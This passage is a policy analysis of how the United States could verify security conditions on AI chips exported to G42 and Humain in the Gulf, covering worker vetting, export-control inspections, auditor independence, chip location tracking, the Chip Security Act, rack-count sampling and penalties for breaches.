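The best remedy is for the American partner to run a second check on the small group of workers who install networks, locks or cameras, or who enter finished server halls. If that group is 500 of the 5,000 workers, reviewing their files at two hours each would take 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person. Reviewing everyone would take five people a full year, and most of the other 4,500 are laborers who do work such as carrying steel. The partner could also compare its results with the state's. If it rejects several people who hold state passes, the passes are a weaker safeguard than they seem.

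### How the United States builds its own sensitive sites

The US government has Americans with security clearances build the embassy rooms that will hold secrets, rather than relying on host-state checks. Local workers can build other parts of the embassy while American technicians watch them. Guards protect the materials for the sensitive rooms from shipment until installation. Buyers may also pick these materials at random from a supplier's general stock, so nobody can know in advance which cable will end up in the embassy.

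The United States adopted many of these precautions after American officials found listening devices in its new Moscow embassy in the 1980s. The devices were inside concrete sections that Soviet workers had made away from the site. The government eventually removed the top floors and rebuilt them with American materials and American workers who had security clearances. The building opened in 2000, more than 20 years after construction began.

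These methods would be far too slow and expensive for a whole campus, and excessive for a hall that serves ordinary business customers. But a developer could use some of them in the rooms that hold model weights and the main network connections. Random selection from stock costs almost nothing, and watching a crew of 20 for a month costs little more. The Moscow case also shows a risk of prefabrication, which data center builders use heavily to save time. If a factory delivers a power or cooling room with the wiring already inside its walls, inspecting it on arrival at the campus is too late.

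### The ban on Chinese nationals

G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centers, according to Semafor. Georgia Adamson, a CSIS researcher who has toured one in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief that many of these sites bar Chinese nationals from entering at all. She considered the security controls there robust in many ways.

It isn't clear when the ban begins, because a building site is not yet a data center. A Chinese engineer could have supervised work on the cable ducts before the ban took effect. An inspector should ask for the date the ban started at each site and compare it with the gate log.

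The main argument for the ban is that Beijing has unusual power over its citizens. China's intelligence law requires them to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives at home. In a relevant case in January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers. The ban is also easy to enforce, since a guard only has to check a passport. And Chinese contractors would find it difficult to work on the site, because they usually bring their own managers.

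The nationality ban addresses only one kind of risk. Chinese intelligence also recruits people of other nationalities. For example, Korbein Schultz, a US Army analyst, went to prison in 2025 for selling military documents to a contact he believed lived in Hong Kong. An Indian technician who works for a Chinese camera maker would pass the guard's check, as would a Pakistani laborer in debt. A Chinese engineer who logs in from Shenzhen never shows a passport. The ban therefore needs to be combined with employer checks and limits on remote access.

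Citizenship can also change, so vetters can learn little about a person's past from a current passport. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, became an American and then, according to CSIS, gave up his US citizenship for an Emirati one. A ban on Chinese nationals doesn't apply to him, and there is no good reason why it should. Extending the ban to everyone born in China would cover people who have changed citizenship, but it would also exclude Americans, Canadians and Singaporeans who left as children, and the UAE would have to exclude the head of the company it is counting on.

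The fairness objection to the ban is serious. Several hundred thousand Chinese citizens live in the UAE, and hardly any of them are spies. The ban denies all of them these jobs because of something their government might do. Emirati labor law forbids employment discrimination based on national origin, though G42 could argue that citizenship is different or that the ban protects national security. In the United States, an employer generally can't turn away a Chinese citizen with permanent residence because of national origin, unless a security requirement applies. Microsoft could therefore end up with a stricter rule in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia for similar processors.

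The nationality ban would be easier to defend if G42 applied it only to server halls, network rooms and security systems, where one person can do great harm and supervisors can't watch every movement. Elsewhere, G42 could vet workers by their employers, debts and access, which would also identify risky workers whom the ban misses. But this vetting takes judgement, and the people doing it would work for G42, its contractors and the Emirati state. An American official who doesn't trust them may prefer a crude rule that anyone can apply by checking a passport.

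## Checking that the conditions are kept

An operator that meets every condition when its first chips arrive can still break several later, so checks must continue for as long as the site runs. BIS, the companies and outside auditors each do part of this work, and G42 plans to add software that reports where its chips are and how customers use them.

| Method | Who does it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
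|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | BIS, usually through an officer posted abroad | Whether the chips are at the declared site that day | Who logs in remotely, or what happens after the visit |
| Company report | The operator, exporter or chipmaker | Chip stocks, customers and known lapses | Anything the company hides or has not noticed |
| Outside audit | An independent firm | Whether controls work in practice | Anything the auditor cannot reach or would rather not find |
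| Chip location check | Software from the chipmaker | Roughly where a working chip is | Which building it is in, or who is using it |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | G42, if it builds the system | How much computing each account consumes | Who is behind an account |

### Visits by American officials

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes a few end-use checks before it approves a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and nearly all the rest after delivery. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, only 54 of them before a license, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export Control Officers, the BIS staff posted to American embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the total, or roughly 1,620. They did just over 1,400 the year before, according to the findings of a bill on congress.wiki.

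BIS has few of these officers. It had 12 abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25, which BIS's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise to more than 65. Either BIS doubled the number in about a year, or the two figures cover different things, such as filled and funded posts. If 12 officers made most of the checks in fiscal 2025, each made about 135, or more than two a week, spread over several countries. At that pace, an officer can look at the goods and compare serial numbers with the shipping papers, but has no time to work out who is renting a hall full of processors.

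BIS says in the Federal Register that it "maintains an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE". It does not say how many officers it has there, and its annual report does not break down its checks by country, so outsiders can't tell whether an officer has ever inspected a G42 server hall. BIS describes the work there as keeping smuggling networks from exploiting the country's ports and logistics companies. Any officer there therefore has many ordinary shipments to check as well as the AI campus.

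American officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi and need the cooperation of the company and the Emirati government to enter a data center. A company that refuses takes a risk, because BIS can put it on a watch list or deny it American goods after a failed or inconclusive check. But hosts usually know that an officer is coming, and a visit covers only a few hours of a server rental that can last years.

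The July 2026 rule also reduces the number of licenses that could lead to a visit. BIS expected the rule to cut applications by about 50 a year, for chips and other goods combined. That is few compared with the 30,500 it handled in 2025, but a single chip license can cover tens of thousands of processors.

More money would help BIS check that the conditions are kept. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that "our resources are spread thin" (Peters 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Torres Trade Law. The 2027 request would raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions. Congress may not grant all of it, and new officers need training before they can assess a data center. GAO found in 2025 that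 BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

### Reports from the companies

BIS gets most of its information from the companies, though the reporting requirements for G42 and Humain are unpublished. A useful report would give each processor's serial number and rack position, which an inspector could check, rather than only a total. It would also list the processors that had broken or moved and name the customers.

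A signed report has some value even when BIS doubts it, because lying to BIS is itself a violation. It is much less useful when the operator has missed a problem, such as a hidden cable, and reports in good faith that there is none.

Chipmakers also check their customers. Nvidia says it will continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia knows its hardware better than any official does, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants to keep selling to the customer. Its repair records may be better evidence than its visits. In a hall with tens of thousands of processors, some will fail every week, so a site that never asks for replacements may not have the chips it reports.

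Builders can be liable too. Peters told Congress that Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories and data centers, received a $1.5 million penalty for failing to prevent transfers within the same country to companies on the Entity List. A contractor in Abu Dhabi that lets controlled equipment pass to a subcontractor barred from receiving it could face a similar case.

### The outside consultant at KAUST

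The clearest example of an outside check in the Gulf is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, holds American chips under an export license, and the machine's AI section ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. According to *Verifying the Stack*, a July 2026 white paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, the Commerce Department approved the firm as the project's "third-party security consultant".

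The firm describes the role only in general terms. Such a consultant joins at the design stage, stays through operation, and verifies compliance continuously instead of once a year. The work covers who can use the system, where the hardware goes, what users do with it and what they produce. The license required controls on AI models, screening of end uses and rules for data. KAUST gave much of this work to a research committee in place since 2009, so a site does not always need a new body to meet such conditions.

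In its white paper, Alvarez & Marsal does not publish the license conditions or say who pays it, how often its staff visit, whether KAUST sees its findings before BIS does, or whether it has ever found a breach. The paper confirms that the role exists and that Commerce approved the firm, but it is not evidence that the controls work. The firm says the arrangement may be the most demanding ever applied to an AI system, but it is describing its own client.

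Alvarez & Marsal discloses a second interest. Its team, "while at another professional services firm", helped to design and implement G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). The white paper presents KAUST and G42 as the two proofs that this kind of security works, and the team worked on both. The firm tells readers to weigh its analysis accordingly, and nothing in the paper suggests that it now audits G42. If it did, it would be inspecting its own team's work. People who designed a control tend to test for the failures they already thought of, and they would have to admit a mistake to report any others.

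American accounting rules forbid a firm to audit a public company's financial systems if it designed them. The KAUST model makes such a separation difficult, because a consultant involved from the design stage may end up verifying controls it suggested. Qualified people are also scarce, and Alvarez & Marsal calls talent the main constraint. It expects a typical large program to need 12 to 36 months to set up full assurance, at a single-digit percentage of the total cost. One percent of the $30 billion for Stargate UAE would be $300 million, so a firm with this work will not want to upset the client.

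BIS could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself, barring firms that designed the operator's controls in the previous few years, and requiring the auditor to send its findings to BIS and the operator at the same time. Alvarez & Marsal lists accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules as open questions on which it should not have special influence. Neither G42 nor Humain has said whether its approval requires a consultant like KAUST's.

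### G42's common operating picture

In late February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system that would show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It calls this a common operating picture (COP). It also plans to track the use of its processors cryptographically, with "token-level tracking", which it does not define. A token could be a piece of text that a language model processes or a digital credential that identifies a user, and tracking one would produce very different records from tracking the other.

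The next day Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House hearing. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg called it a pilot "on a voluntary basis" and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters. G42's announcement promised regulators only "structured engagement channels", which might mean a live display in Washington or a quarterly meeting.

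The US–UAE working group first met on March 26, 2026, about nine months later than the May 2025 agreement had called for, which was within 30 days. Officials from the Commerce, Energy, Defense and Treasury departments took part, and the Emirati side said it wanted closer alignment with American standards while keeping its "sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*. The State Department's summary said only that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" a COP, Bloomberg Government reported.

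The COP is probably not running today. Three months after that summary, Alvarez & Marsal wrote that G42's wider assurance framework "has produced" two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42. But G42's partners and subsidiaries released those models in December 2025 and October 2023, before G42 announced the framework, so their release doesn't show whether the tracking works. Until G42 demonstrates the COP to someone outside the company, an inspector should treat it as a plan.

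Because the COP is voluntary, G42 could also drop it without violating the EAR. BIS could change that by making the COP a condition of a future license.

### What the location of a chip reveals

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of what G42 has promised. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the processor first proves its identity by signing a message with a key built into the hardware. The software then measures how long messages take to travel between the processor and Nvidia's servers.

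Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within one millisecond can be no more than 100 kilometres away. China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there could not reply to an Abu Dhabi server in less than 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because ordinary network congestion can cause the same delay.

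The method is therefore good at identifying the country a chip is in but not the building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing another outlet, reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A rack moved from a G42 hall to an unapproved company across the road would appear not to have moved. A skilled attacker might also fool the software, for instance by extracting the chip's key and using it to respond from Abu Dhabi while the chip worked elsewhere.

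On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies that mainly rent out AI processors. Core42 and Humain may both fit that description. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors so far. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, a list of chips or a penalty for customers who refuse. The signed identity check works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, so it works on the GB300s approved for G42 and Humain but not on older Nvidia chips or the AMD and Cerebras systems that Gulf companies also use.

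Location checks make a site harder to secure, because the processors need a connection to servers outside the building. In a hall designed to minimize such connections, the operator should send this traffic through a single guarded route and log it. TechInformed reports that Nvidia says its chips have no back door that would let anyone control them remotely. If so, the tool can reveal a stolen chip but cannot switch it off.

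Tracking use is harder than tracking location. A processor can sign a record of how many hours each account used it, and nobody could alter that record without leaving a trace. But the record would not show whether an Emirati account holder was reselling its hours to a company in Shenzhen. Alvarez & Marsal calls this "vicarious use" and concedes that checking end use at scale is "only partially solved". Inspectors could read what customers send and receive, but this conflicts with confidentiality and with Gulf laws requiring data to stay in the country. Monitoring the computing load avoids that conflict but does not identify the user.

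### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

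*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Congress moved in July 2026 to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which angered Beijing. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it hasn't yet, and the final wording may differ from earlier versions.

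The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location signals, so the bill does not require location tracking in every case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and objects that it calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because an operator that knows the date of an audit can borrow racks for the day.

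If the act passes this month on those terms, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW will probably have its chips by then, and the March text appears to apply only to chips that companies export or transfer after the requirement starts. The requirement would therefore add little for the first buildings unless the Commerce Department extended it to chips already abroad.

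The act's sponsor has also described a more ambitious idea, in which chips would need a cryptographic license that expires unless renewed. Washington could then disable stolen processors, but it could also disable lawful ones in Abu Dhabi, and a government that insists on making its own decisions is unlikely to welcome that.

### Counting the racks

A physical count is still the most direct way to find missing hardware. The 35,000 chips approved for each company would fill about 486 racks at 72 to a rack. Suppose that someone has removed five racks, or 360 chips, and that an officer has time to check 50 rack positions at random. The chance that the sample misses all five gaps is:

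(436/486) × (435/485) × (434/484) × (433/483) × (432/482) ≈ 0.58

The officer would therefore have about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Raising that to 95 percent would require checking about 220 racks, nearly half the hall. If the approval means 70,000 processors, as it might, there would be about 972 racks, and an officer who checked 50 of them would have only a 23 percent chance of finding a gap.

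A full count would find all five gaps. At five minutes a rack, counting all 486 would take one person about 40 hours, or one working week. Sampling makes sense for the hundreds of thousands of optical modules in a large hall, but it is hard to justify for racks that cost millions of dollars each.

The count must cover serial numbers and not just cabinets, because an empty cabinet looks much like a full one from the aisle. The inspector can see that each rack is real and running, and the chips' signed identities can confirm what is inside without anyone opening it. If G42 spreads the campus over several sites, inspectors should count them all on the same day, because the operator could otherwise move racks between sites and have them counted twice.

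### What no count will find

Counting the equipment, in full or by sample, does not reveal a compromised component. A switch with altered firmware can be in the right rack with the right serial number, and a location check would still confirm that every processor near it was in Abu Dhabi. Counting also misses altered building work, such as an extra fiber behind a wall or a door controller that a departed installer can still operate remotely.

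End-use checks usually come too late to help, because chips tend to ship when the building is almost finished.

The remedy is to inspect during construction. Builders already do this for things like concrete and fire safety, using "hold points", stages at which work must stop until an inspector signs off. The operator and its American partner can add hold points before crews close a cable route, switch on the power in a network room or hand over the door system. The partner can also send a few randomly chosen devices from each delivery to a laboratory that takes them apart and compares their firmware with the manufacturer's copy. A consultant who is present from the design stage, as at KAUST, is well placed to carry out these checks, though such early involvement can make the consultant less independent.

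Inspectors have weaker options in a finished building, such as the first two in Abu Dhabi. They can open panels at random and push a camera through the ducts. They can also send a pulse of light down each fiber and time the reflections, which gives the cable's length and shows most joints. A fiber that is 40 metres longer than the drawings show, or that has an unrecorded joint, should be examined further. The light test works only on cables the inspector knows about.

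### What Washington can do about a breach

The simplest penalty is to withhold the next shipment. This threat is strong against Humain, which still needs licenses, and against G42 and Core42, whose license-free status expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS can also suspend or revoke existing licenses.

Washington has recently used export controls to withdraw AI models as well. On June 12, 2026, a government directive required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. By July it had begun to restore access for vetted users, and the directive was in litigation. Alvarez & Marsal concludes that Gulf operators are safer with computing power on their own premises. That is true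 only if they also control the models. If Washington barred OpenAI from serving customers from Stargate UAE, the racks would still run, but OpenAI, the main tenant, would have much less use for them.

BIS says that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters still told Congress that the limits were too low to deter violators, though they can reach billions of dollars for AI chips. Fines also can't enforce a security promise that isn't in a license or regulation.

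BIS also has to discover the violation first. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The investigation, which BIS jointly led, shows that the agency can pursue a senior executive, but the alleged scheme ran for a long time before anyone stopped it.

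None of these cases involved a company as important to a partner government as G42 or Humain. BIS has punished Emirati parties before, and added two to the Entity List in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). But listing G42 would strand Microsoft's investment, stop work on OpenAI's largest site in the Gulf and insult a military partner during a war with Iran. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. After the March meeting, the State Department called the chip agreements "ironclad", even though access is supposed to depend on compliance.

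BIS has its own stake in the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which its annual report lists among its achievements for 2025. If it announced that a partner had broken its promises, it would be admitting that one of those deals had gone wrong. New additions to the Entity List also fell sharply in the first year of the Trump administration, although prosecutions and fines continued, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026).

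Small breaches will therefore probably lead to private conversations. Helberg told the House that when Washington raises concerns about dealings with China, the UAE "has worked to address those concerns". Such conversations may well fix the problem, and sooner than a court case would. But they leave no public record, so other operators don't learn what BIS will tolerate, and Congress can't tell a site with no breaches from one whose breaches stayed private.

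Washington would have more credible options if it prepared penalties less severe than cutting off a partner's chips. It could delay one shipment, require a full count within ten days, or make the operator pay for an auditor that BIS chooses. The decision on G42 and Core42, due by April 6, 2027, is a good opportunity to start. BIS could grant a shorter extension and make the next one depend on the results of a count and an independent audit.
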